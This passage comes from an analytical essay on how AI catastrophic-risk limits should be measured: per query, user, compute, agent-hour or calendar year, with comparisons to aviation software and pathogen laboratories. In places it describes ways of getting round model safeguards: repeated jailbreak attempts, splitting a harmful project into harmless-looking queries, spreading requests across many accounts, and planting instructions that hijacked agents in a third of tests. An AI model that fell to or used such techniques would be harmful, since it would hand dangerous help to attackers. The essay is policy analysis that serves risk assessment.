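| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion |

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p. Any change to the model that could affect the failure rate also restarts the count.

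The same argument arose over aircraft software long before it arose over AI. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per hour for safety-critical software, because it would take far too long. Models that predict reliability from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs would also need impractical amounts of testing. Engineers also could not have separate teams write several versions of a program and multiply their failure rates, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as showing that the whole system is safe.

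Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, partly by asking what a failure-free record should lead someone to expect. For a tester with almost no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability of getting through another s hours after t hours without a failure is

t ÷ (t + s)

A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only even odds of another thousand. For the same odds of a billion failure-free hours, a tester would need to have already seen about a billion. Littlewood and Strigini thought other evidence, such as mathematical proofs, good development practices and experience with similar programs, could support stronger claims than testing alone, but not a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

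This much testing is more feasible for AI. A developer can run a million copies of a model at once, so 3 billion queries might take days rather than centuries. At one cent per query the test would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford for a major release. Testing a limit of one in a trillion would cost $30 billion, which is more than the developer could afford.

Someone would also have to judge the 3 billion responses. An automated judge that wrongly flagged one response in a million would leave 3,000 false alarms for people to read, and a judge that missed half of all failures would double the number of queries needed. The test queries would have to resemble real ones, including kinds that people have not thought of yet. The test would count only harmful responses, so the developer would still have to estimate how often a harmful response leads to a catastrophe.

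AI developers could try to multiply the larger, measured failure probabilities of separate safeguards, as aircraft manufacturers do with components. But Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, because the safeguards may not fail independently. One prompt may get past both a filter and the model's own refusals.

### When the attacker chooses the query

Developers can measure a rate per query before and after a release, compare two versions of a model on the same test, and notice within days if a change has raised the rate. A limit per model doesn't give such quick feedback. These advantages are greatest when failures come from ordinary use, where past queries are a reasonable guide to future ones.

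Attackers are different because they look for the queries that work. Suppose a jailbreak always succeeds, and attackers use it a thousand times among a billion queries. The average rate of harmful answers is one in a million. If the company then adds a popular feature that generates nine billion more harmless queries, the rate falls to one in ten million, but the attackers still get their thousand answers. The company could then meet a limit ten times stricter without improving its safeguards.

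Counting only dangerous queries, as xAI did, prevents this dilution. The rate then depends on which dangerous queries the tester picks. xAI's results for its two latest models show how much, in the share of attacks that got the model to help:

| Attacks | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT, a public test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long-horizon jailbreaks | not reported | 1.0% |

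The newer model is 18 times more resistant on one test and 2.6 times less resistant on another. Its three rates differ by a factor of about a hundred. xAI keeps updating its set of standard jailbreaks, which is good practice but also means a company could pass a limit by choosing attacks it has already learned to block.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt at a restricted query has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, about 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one answer. A limit of 1 in 20 might therefore delay a determined person by only an afternoon. A limit on what an expert team can extract with a fixed amount of time and money would be more informative than a limit on the rate per attempt.

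### When one query is not one act

Many harmful projects would take more than one query. Someone developing a weapon might need answers to 20 separate questions, and could get them in about 400 attempts if the model answered 1 in 20. The person could also break the project into questions that look harmless individually. Because a per-query limit considers each response separately, every response might then pass the test even though together they amount to serious help.

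Agents create the opposite problem, since one request may start hours of work. Judging by xAI's figures, results from chat don't carry over to agents. Grok 4.20 complied with at most 2% of harmful requests in chat, even with jailbreaks, but with 30% on AgentHarm, which asks models to carry out tasks such as fraud and cybercrime. In another test, attackers hijacked an agent 33% of the time by planting instructions in the material it was working on.

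The effect of a per-query limit also depends heavily on how a query is defined. Suppose an agent calls its underlying model 1,000 times during an eight-hour task. The task gets the same risk allowance as a request for a recipe if it counts as one query, and 1,000 times that allowance if each call counts. Neither allowance reflects what the agent could do with its permissions.

The agent-hour avoids this ambiguity, but the amount of activity in an hour also varies. If agents become twice as fast, the same hourly limit allows half as much risk per task. A hundred agents working together for an hour could also do things that one agent could not do in a hundred hours, such as attack many targets at once.

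Measurement is weakest here too. OpenAI identifies realistic simulation of tool use as a central challenge for its forecasts and reports signs of progress. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to longer conversations by simulating the user's replies, but have not done so. For now, a limit per agent-hour would have to rely on controlled trials of whole tasks, and there would be too few trials to show that a failure rate is very low. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 eight-hour tasks without a serious failure would support a claim that the rate of such failures is at most about 1 in 1,000 per task.

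## Limits per user and per unit of compute

When exposure is counted per query, someone who sends 400 queries to get the 20 answers needed for a weapon spreads one plan across 400 units of exposure. A limit per user would cover the whole plan with a single allowance. Limits per user suit hazards that depend on how many people want to do harm and are able to, while limits per unit of compute or per agent-hour suit hazards that depend on how much work AI systems do on their own.

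### When risk follows the person

For deliberate misuse, the expected number of catastrophes in a year is roughly

users × share who are capable and malicious × chance that each of them succeeds

The number of messages doesn't appear in this formula. An attacker may send 50 messages or 5,000, and an ordinary user who asks for twice as many recipes adds nothing to the danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a model's abilities an imperfect proxy for risk, partly because risk also depends on the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors.

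If one in 10 million users is a capable attacker, a model with 100 million users has 10 attackers. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.001 a year, or 1 in 100 billion per user. A better model may give the skill to people who previously had only the motive, which would increase the share of capable attackers and so the risk per user, even if the number of users stayed the same.

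Figures on mental health show how much results can differ between counting users and counting messages. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how many of its weekly users, and how many of their messages, show possible signs of three kinds of distress. All three can be serious for the people concerned, but none is a catastrophic risk.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
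|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

The ratios are rough. Because of rounding, the first could be from about 4 to 15. In the second row, the user figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so a like-for-like ratio would probably be higher than 3.

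The share of users affected is larger than the share of messages because one worrying message is enough to count a user, and most of that user's other messages are about something else. A ratio of 7 between the two shares means that the average affected user sent one worrying message for every seven messages of any kind sent by the average user. If users average 21 messages a week, affected users average three worrying ones.

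The choice of unit affects how large the problem looks. Çelebi (2025) points out in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* that 0.15% of the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time was over a million people a week. If everyone doubled their ordinary messages, the share of worrying messages would halve, but the number of people in distress would stay the same.

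Unlike a share of messages, a share of users also needs a stated time period. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to about 3.6%, if they are different people each week. A limit "per user" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it covers a week, a year or the whole time someone has an account.

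These figures count people in distress rather than measuring the rate of harm, which depends partly on how the model responds. OpenAI estimated that its update had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, which would lower the risk per user even if the number of users in distress stayed the same.

Assessing risk per user can also reveal dangers that no single message shows. OpenAI notes that signs of risk may be spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. Its work on recognising these signs covers self-harm and harm to others, and the company may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

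Malicious users would be much harder to count than distressed ones. OpenAI explains that when a problem is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more people without it than with it. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 100 million users above, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most 10 correct flags. A developer would have to estimate the number of attackers from other evidence, such as crime records, and the result would depend on that number as much as on the model's safeguards.

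### Accounts, customers and access tiers

Companies can count accounts more easily than they can count people. One attacker can spread requests over many accounts, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI models while they run, includes this tactic among its threats. Under a limit per account, an attacker with ten accounts would get ten allowances. The extra accounts would also increase the denominator, so the average risk per account would fall as the attacker became harder to detect. Shared accounts have the reverse effect, because a laboratory where 30 people use one login counts as a single user.

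Business customers create a bigger gap between the number of accounts and the number of people served. If a developer has 100 million direct users and sells access to 1,000 businesses with 100,000 customers each, its models serve 200 million people, but it has only 100,001,000 accounts. Some businesses also send requests from automated programs with no person behind them.

Regulators could require businesses to report how many people they serve and to give each person a stable pseudonym, so that the developer could recognise a pattern of use without learning anyone's name. That would still be harder than checking who rents a large computing cluster. Ansari points out that identity checks on training involve large customers who commit to long jobs, while checks on use would have to cover huge numbers of small, often automated requests. Monitoring queries also intrudes on users' privacy in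 a way that monitoring training runs does not.

Access tiers complicate the unit further. The capability thresholds in current frameworks say little about who may obtain a capability, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes using the same thresholds to assign users to tiers. Suppose a developer gives its standard model to the public and a version with fewer refusals to vetted scientists. The scientists are few, but more of them have the skills to cause a catastrophe, and the stronger version would help them more:

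| | General public | Vetted scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Capable attackers, on average | 10 | 0.1 |
| Chance that each succeeds in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected catastrophes per year | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Risk per user per year | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10 million |

The public and the scientists add the same amount to the total risk, but the risk per scientist is 10,000 times higher. A uniform limit of 1 in 100 billion per user would rule out the scientists' version, while one loose enough to allow it would permit the public version to cause ten catastrophes a year. Each tier needs its own limit, and the sensible way to set them is to divide one total risk limit between the tiers.

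### Compute for training and compute for use

Existing laws count only the computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. Ansari compared these rules with the UK's emerging approach and found that none imposes obligations based on the computation used to run a model.

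A training compute threshold is meant to trigger scrutiny rather than to limit risk. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, but a useful one because regulators can measure it easily and forecast it early. They recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not to decide whether an activity may go ahead.

Developers can also get around a training-compute threshold. Ansari cites four techniques from earlier work: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model runs. The last needs no extra training. An ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that responds in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that can sample many responses or reason at length. The second model would be well under the European threshold, but its users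 might get the same ability.

That is one reason to consider the computation spent running models as a unit of exposure. Another is that it can measure both a request for a recipe and a week of autonomous work, without anyone having to decide how many queries each one contains. Companies already bill customers by the token, the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes, so they have records of token use.

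An outside party could also check them. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud computing companies to act as record-keepers and verifiers for regulators. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on verifying limits on training, explains that governments could require data centres to produce logs and that chips could one day certify cryptographically how they were used. It also warns that every additional measure of assurance may expose valuable information.

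Ansari rates 15 of 20 possible mechanisms for governing running models as having a commercial basis today, but none as adequate against a state-level company or agency that wants to evade it. A meter also measures only the amount of computation, so the logs may look the same whether a model used a million operations to check a bridge design or to plan an attack.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to limit AI risk to a stated probability per token, per unit of compute or per agent-hour. The closest measure is the "effective compute-at-risk" in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows from the way bank regulators weight assets by riskiness:

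compute-at-risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model trained with 10^26 operations that scores 0.5 and 0.2 has a compute-at-risk of 10^25. The formula uses training compute rather than running compute, and it doesn't include a probability of harm. The scores also depend on competitors' systems. If a rival releases a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the first model's autonomy score halves, although the model is just as dangerous as before. This would be a defect in a risk limit, though the proposal presents it as an advantage because the measure keeps up with the industry.

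*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests ceilings on how much agency a developer may build into a system, comparing them to proposed treaty caps on training compute. Such a ceiling would limit what an agent can do, but an agent below it could run for any number of hours.

### Why a unit of compute does not stay the same size

A computing operation yields more AI ability in 2026 than it did a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's November report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

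Gains in efficiency loosen a ceiling on computation, because a developer can get more ability without exceeding it, but they tighten a limit on risk per operation. Suppose a task takes 10^18 operations and carries a one-in-a-billion risk, which is 1 in 10^27 per operation. If a better method needs only 10^17 operations and the risk of the task is the same, the risk per operation rises to 1 in 10^26. A developer that was exactly at the limit would now be at ten times the limit, although the task is no more dangerous.

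A limit on risk per unit of compute is easy to game, because a developer could halve the risk per operation by making the model do twice as much pointless computation. The expense would make this less tempting than counting extra accounts to meet a per-user limit, but a limit should not reward waste.

OpenAI's proposed perplexity limits would avoid the problem by measuring ability directly. But Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave no number when he proposed them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

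### Agent-hours

The agent-hour is the closest AI equivalent of the flight hour. It measures how long a system has been acting, which is roughly how long something has had a chance to go wrong. It also covers work inside the company, so it would have counted the testing in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI already measures AI agents' work in agent workdays, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The company defines an agent workday as eight hours of continuous work by an AI agent, and the number of agent workdays per researcher per day has grown from 0.5 to 5.7. For a company with 1,000 researchers and 250 working days a year, that would be an increase from 1 million to 11.4 million agent-hours a year. Under a rate limit of one in a billion per agent-hour, the expected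 number of catastrophes allowed would rise from 0.001 to 0.011 a year.

Spending followed a similar pattern. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents cost about $1,500 a day in September and $2,400 in October. If prices held steady, a limit per unit of compute would have allowed 62% more risk from that researcher's agents in October than in September.

An hour is also a poor measure of how much an agent can do. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A task that takes a person 16 hours might take an agent four, so the limit would count four hours of exposure for two working days of skilled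 work.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a rate that would lengthen them roughly 17-fold in a year. In May it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The measurement problem persists, according to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

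A regulator could try to correct for speed by measuring exposure in human working hours, but these aren't a uniform unit either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

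The horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR treats human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Such an error would be large for a conversion factor but small compared with the uncertainty about the probability of a catastrophe.

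The length of real work tasks that agents can complete may be growing more slowly than METR's tests suggest. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Ramez Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. OpenAI's figures are hard to compare over time, because employees may have given the agents harder tasks as they improved. Both kinds of evidence show that agents can do longer tasks than they could in the spring, so a limit per agent-hour should not rest on safety tests from six months earlier.

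### Hours that depend on each other

A limit per agent-hour counts a thousand agents working for one hour the same as one agent working for a thousand hours. METR rejects this equivalence for time horizons. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because none depends on the others, whereas each step in a long task depends on what came before.

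Risk can also build up over a long task. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, when parts of the model's safety training may degrade. Suppose an agent's risk is one in a billion in its first hour and rises by one in a billion each hour after that. An 8-hour task then carries a total risk of 36 in a billion, or 4.5 in a billion per hour. An 80-hour task carries 3,240 in a billion, or 40.5 in a billion per hour. A developer that tested only 8-hour tasks and applied their hourly risk to 80-hour tasks would underestimate the risk by a factor of nine.

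The kind of work matters as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its time horizon and always failed on another third. Such failures depend much more on the task than on chance. If dangerous behaviour follows the same pattern, a thousand safe hours on one kind of work are little evidence of safety on another.

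Agents that work together break the link between rate and exposure altogether. The rate per hour then depends on how many agents are running. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 4 agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of causing a catastrophe alone, and each pair that can communicate adds another one in a billion:

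| Agents running together | Pairs | Total risk per hour, in billionths | Risk per agent-hour, in billionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 120 | 136 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 | 50.5 |

Real agents won't all interact, and many groups will be no more dangerous than their members would be separately. Some groups could be much more dangerous than the table shows, if an attack needs a minimum number of agents to work. Either way, a rate from tests on single agents doesn't apply to a group. One remedy would be to count every set of agents that can exchange information as one unit, much as the new American reactor rules count several reactors as one plant, and to test the largest group the developer intends to run.

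### Laboratory-years and worker-years

Biologists have had a similar dispute over risky pathogen research. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, estimated the chance that work on newly created, highly transmissible viruses would start a pandemic. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such experiments, quotes a summary of their estimates. Infection data from laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest, gave a probability of a pandemic of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Data from a US government research institute gave 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year.

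The two estimates are hard to reconcile. A laboratory normally has more than one worker, so the risk per laboratory-year should be higher than the risk per worker-year, but the estimated risk per worker-year is five to six times as high. With two full-time workers per laboratory, the second estimate converts to 0.1% to 1.2% per laboratory-year, ten to twelve times the first. The estimates came from different data, so the gap may reflect real differences between the laboratories, but a reader who saw only one estimate would not know about the gap.

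Lipsitch and Inglesby also multiplied these probabilities by a possible death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion. The summary gives 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The lower figure seems to come from multiplying the smaller death toll by the higher probability, since 0.01% of 2 million is only 200.

Changing only the denominator can greatly change an infection rate. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* lists 11 infections that American laboratories reported between 2004 and 2010, none of which killed anyone or spread further. It also gives counts of 10,639 workers approved to handle dangerous agents in 2010 and 1,362 level-3 laboratories in 2008. That is about one infection a year per 6,800 workers, or one per 870 laboratories. These rates are only approximate because the counts come from different years and cover somewhat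 different groups.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did this kind of research on H5N1 bird flu, started from the same data but estimated that, with his laboratory's special precautions, the research would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is once in 1,000 to 10,000 years per laboratory, so the estimates differ by a factor of several million. Changing the unit from workers to laboratories changes the estimate by only a factor of about ten. Most of the disagreement is about how much the precautions reduce the risk, and dividing the risk by several million is reasonable only with strong evidence that they would not fail together.

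A third estimate, by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, used a calendar year. It put the chance of a pandemic from accidents in all such American research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That paper assumed that a quarter of the work takes place in the United States, which gives 0.008% to 0.4% a year for accidents worldwide. It then doubled both figures to include deliberate misuse.

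Converting to the same unit brings the estimates closer together. Fourteen laboratories were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate per laboratory, their combined risk would be 0.14% to 1.4% a year, which overlaps with Gryphon's worldwide range. The comparison is crude, because Gryphon may have counted a different set of experiments.

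Limits on individual laboratories would also fail to cap the total risk. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that a research programme of moderate size would pose substantial risks to human life even on optimistic assumptions. If each laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year, ten laboratories working for ten years would together have a 1% to 10% chance.

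For pathogens, the worker-year is closer to the source of the hazard, because infected workers are the usual route out of a laboratory, while the laboratory-year matches the institution that a regulator can close. AI has the same division, since harm occurs through users or agents but a regulator can hold the company to account. AI also lacks even the poor records that made the biologists' estimates possible. After finishing their assessment, Gryphon's Ritterson and Casagrande called for more basic research on biosafety in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017). AI companies could start with what they already count. If OpenAI published the number of serious incidents among its agents and their total hours, outsiders could calculate a rate from real use.

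## Limits per calendar year

Gryphon Scientific's estimate of pandemic risk covered a calendar year of American research, however many laboratories or workers took part. A limit on AI risk per calendar year would likewise cap the total risk from all the activity it covers. Researchers have proposed time-based limits for AI since at least 2024.

### Proposals that name a period

Koessler and colleagues suggested that a limit might count harm over 12 months, to match the yearly business cycle. A longer period would include more of the harm but make it harder to estimate, and a shorter one would include less and so need a stricter limit. The main drawback they named for 12 months is that someone might need several years to develop a biological weapon, and the limit would not count the resulting attack.

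This proposal is narrower than a total cap. Harm must occur within the 12 months to count toward a decision, such as whether to release a model. Each release would get its own allowance, so the limit is per model even though it mentions a year. A total cap would cover all of the company's releases and other activities that year together.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. It proposes that regulators eventually express this tolerance as probability multiplied by severity per unit of time. Until severity is easier to quantify, a limit could set a maximum yearly probability for a described event, such as "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

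The 10% illustrates the format and is not a recommended value. At that level, the chance of at least one such event in ten years would be 65%. The example also does not specify whether the 10% covers one model, one company or every language model in the world.

Developers can't directly measure a yearly probability while training a model, so Campos and colleagues convert it into pairs of conditions. If a model reaches a certain score on tests of a dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a certain level of effectiveness. The developer works out the pairs in advance by modeling how the ability could lead to harm. If the safeguards fall short, development stops until they improve.

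An earlier SaferAI post, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, argues that companies already choose a number of this kind without publishing it. It describes two people arguing about whether a company's safeguards are sufficient. One thinks a disaster with over a million deaths is quite likely, while the other puts the probability at 5% and finds that acceptable. They disagree about both the size of the risk and how much risk to accept, and a capability threshold does not resolve either disagreement. The 5% figure is also incomplete because it has no time period.

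The nearest thing to an actual yearly figure for AI concerns cybercrime. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate how much a model adds to the world's expected losses from cyberattacks in a year, and compare the result with a reference of $1 billion. For public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they get $67.9 billion. Most of their inputs are their own judgements, so they tested some of them:

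| Assumption | Added expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| AI used by defenders cancels three quarters of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing | $30.7 billion |
| AI used by defenders cancels all of that harm | $18.3 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion | $13.6 billion |

Every row is far above $1 billion, so the conclusion about public access is more reliable than any of the individual figures. In the central case, a developer would have to restrict access enough to remove about 98.5% of the added harm to get below the reference. Anterola and colleagues don't claim that any existing access scheme achieves this, and they don't propose the reference as a rule for release decisions.

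The $1 billion resembles the damage figure in California's SB 53, but that figure applies to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues add up many small crimes over a year, most of them far from catastrophic. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from a thousand thefts of $1 million each, or from a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. A yearly limit on catastrophic risk would have to exclude the thefts. Otherwise, a rise in phishing could use up the whole limit.

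Some reporting duties already follow the calendar, such as Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports and the summaries of internal risk that California normally requires every three months. The US advocacy group ARI (2026) has proposed that the government set binding safety standards on a fixed cycle, receive confidential filings and publish an annual aggregate report. The proposal would also have developers report every quarter, and after any material change, on how far they have automated AI research. These schedules determine how often someone reviews the risk but don't limit it. The filings would still be useful for a cap, because a government that received them from every large developer could try to estimate their total risk, which no single company could calculate.

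### Estimating a year's risk

The most detailed public attempt to estimate yearly AI risk is SaferAI's work on cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading state agencies. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

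In a made-up example, 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $2 million of damage per success, which adds up to $100 million of damage a year. If AI brings in 20 more groups and raises the success rate to 7.5%, the damage rises to $180 million a year.

For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, the researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They divided an attack into steps, such as getting into the network and moving through it, and multiplied together the probability of success at each step, given success at the previous one. Nine human cybersecurity experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular test problems. Each expert gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a degree of confidence in that range. They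 repeated the exercise after a discussion.

A simulation combined the experts' answers by repeatedly picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. This produced a distribution of possible yearly losses. In this scenario, the average increase in risk was above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the expected loss.

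The estimates depended heavily on who made them. Because the human study took so much expert time, the researchers had an AI model play five cybersecurity experts for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human estimates on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, their estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these gaps multiplied, the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

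The AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated yearly loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two. Murray and colleagues suspect the decreases come partly from the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and gave narrower ranges than the original data. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage.

A regulator could skip the model and ask the same experts to estimate the yearly loss directly. This might work as well or better, because the formula treats its factors as independent and defences as fixed. But a profitable kind of attack attracts more criminals, and heavy losses push companies to improve their security. An expert who gives a single figure can allow for both effects. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, multiplying the steps hides their disagreement without resolving it.

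The argument for the longer method is that narrow questions are harder to misunderstand. Two experts who give different yearly totals may have different attacks in mind, and the totals don't show which part of the attack explains the difference. A developer can also use the factor model to see which safeguard would reduce the risk most. For a yearly cap, though, the total matters more than its parts, so a regulator should get both kinds of estimate and investigate any large difference between them. Ransomware attacks happen every year, so data on real losses can eventually help to correct either kind of estimate, but there are no such data for an event that has never happened.

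### The argument from bystanders

The best reason for a cap that doesn't grow with use is that people who don't use AI also bear the risk. Someone who takes ten flights a year instead of one accepts roughly ten times the risk of a crash in return for ten journeys. But someone who never uses AI can still die in a pandemic that another person started with its help. Under a limit per query, the permitted risk to non-users rises tenfold when other people choose to send ten times as many queries.

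Koessler and colleagues mention that regulators judge whether a risk is acceptable partly by whether the people affected consent to it. Passengers consent, at least loosely, when they buy a ticket, but people who don't use AI have done nothing comparable and cannot opt out.

People who never use AI can still benefit from it, for example by receiving a vaccine that it helped researchers develop. This is a good reason to accept some risk from AI, but it supports a limit that grows with use only if the benefits to non-users grow at the same pace. A tenfold rise in queries that consisted mostly of entertainment and advertising copy would do little for them. Under an annual cap, a government that wants to allow more risk has to raise the limit openly and give its reasons, whereas under a limit per query the total rises automatically with use.

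The bystander argument supports a fixed total but doesn't determine how high it should be, and a figure is hard to borrow from other industries. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. Across 8 billion people, that would permit 8,000 expected deaths a year, or eight catastrophes that each kill a thousand people. Each person's risk would be low, but the world would have a disaster every six or seven weeks. But if a catastrophe would kill everyone, an individual's risk equals the probability of the catastrophe, so the same limit caps that probability at one in a million per year.

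Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the annual probability they treat as acceptable ranges from one in a million, in British limits on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss limits on fixed installations and tunnels. Part of the gap may reflect how much activity each limit covers. There is even less guidance for AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes the lack of widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

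### Objections to a fixed cap

A cap that does not vary with use leaves out the benefits of that use. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, which reviews the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, finds that government agencies commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its potential harm when they set acceptable risk. Maritime regulators have calculated how much benefit society must receive to justify the risk of one death. They derived the ratio from aviation, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied it to shipping.

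The same method applied to AI would let the permitted risk rise with revenue, roughly as a limit per query lets it rise with traffic. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue may leave out benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. Revenue also measures what customers will pay, and bystanders are not customers. A cap that a regulator reviews on a published schedule answers the objection better, because the limit can then change with real benefits without following traffic.

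A regulator could also set two limits, as Britain does for nuclear power. A member of the public's risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year, whatever it would cost to reduce, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Under the usual approach, an operator between two such limits must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer whose models are used more and more would have to spend more on safety as it approached the upper limit, instead of being stopped abruptly by a single limit.

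It is also unclear whose activity a yearly cap should cover. Ten equal companies could share a national cap of 1 in 1,000 by taking 1 in 10,000 each. If an eleventh arrives, the other ten must give up part of their shares or the newcomer must stay out. A cap on each company avoids this problem, but then the total permitted risk grows with the number of companies, as it does with the number of reactors under nuclear power's limits.

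Foreign developers are a harder problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading AI country and a rival six months behind it. If the rival keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk lowers the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the probability that one happens anywhere in the world. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when the rival can catch up at a dangerous level of ability. Gan assumed most of the inputs for illustration, so the result shows only that a national cap can backfire. Still, the people at risk live everywhere, and a cap on one country's companies doesn't limit the risk they face from developers elsewhere.

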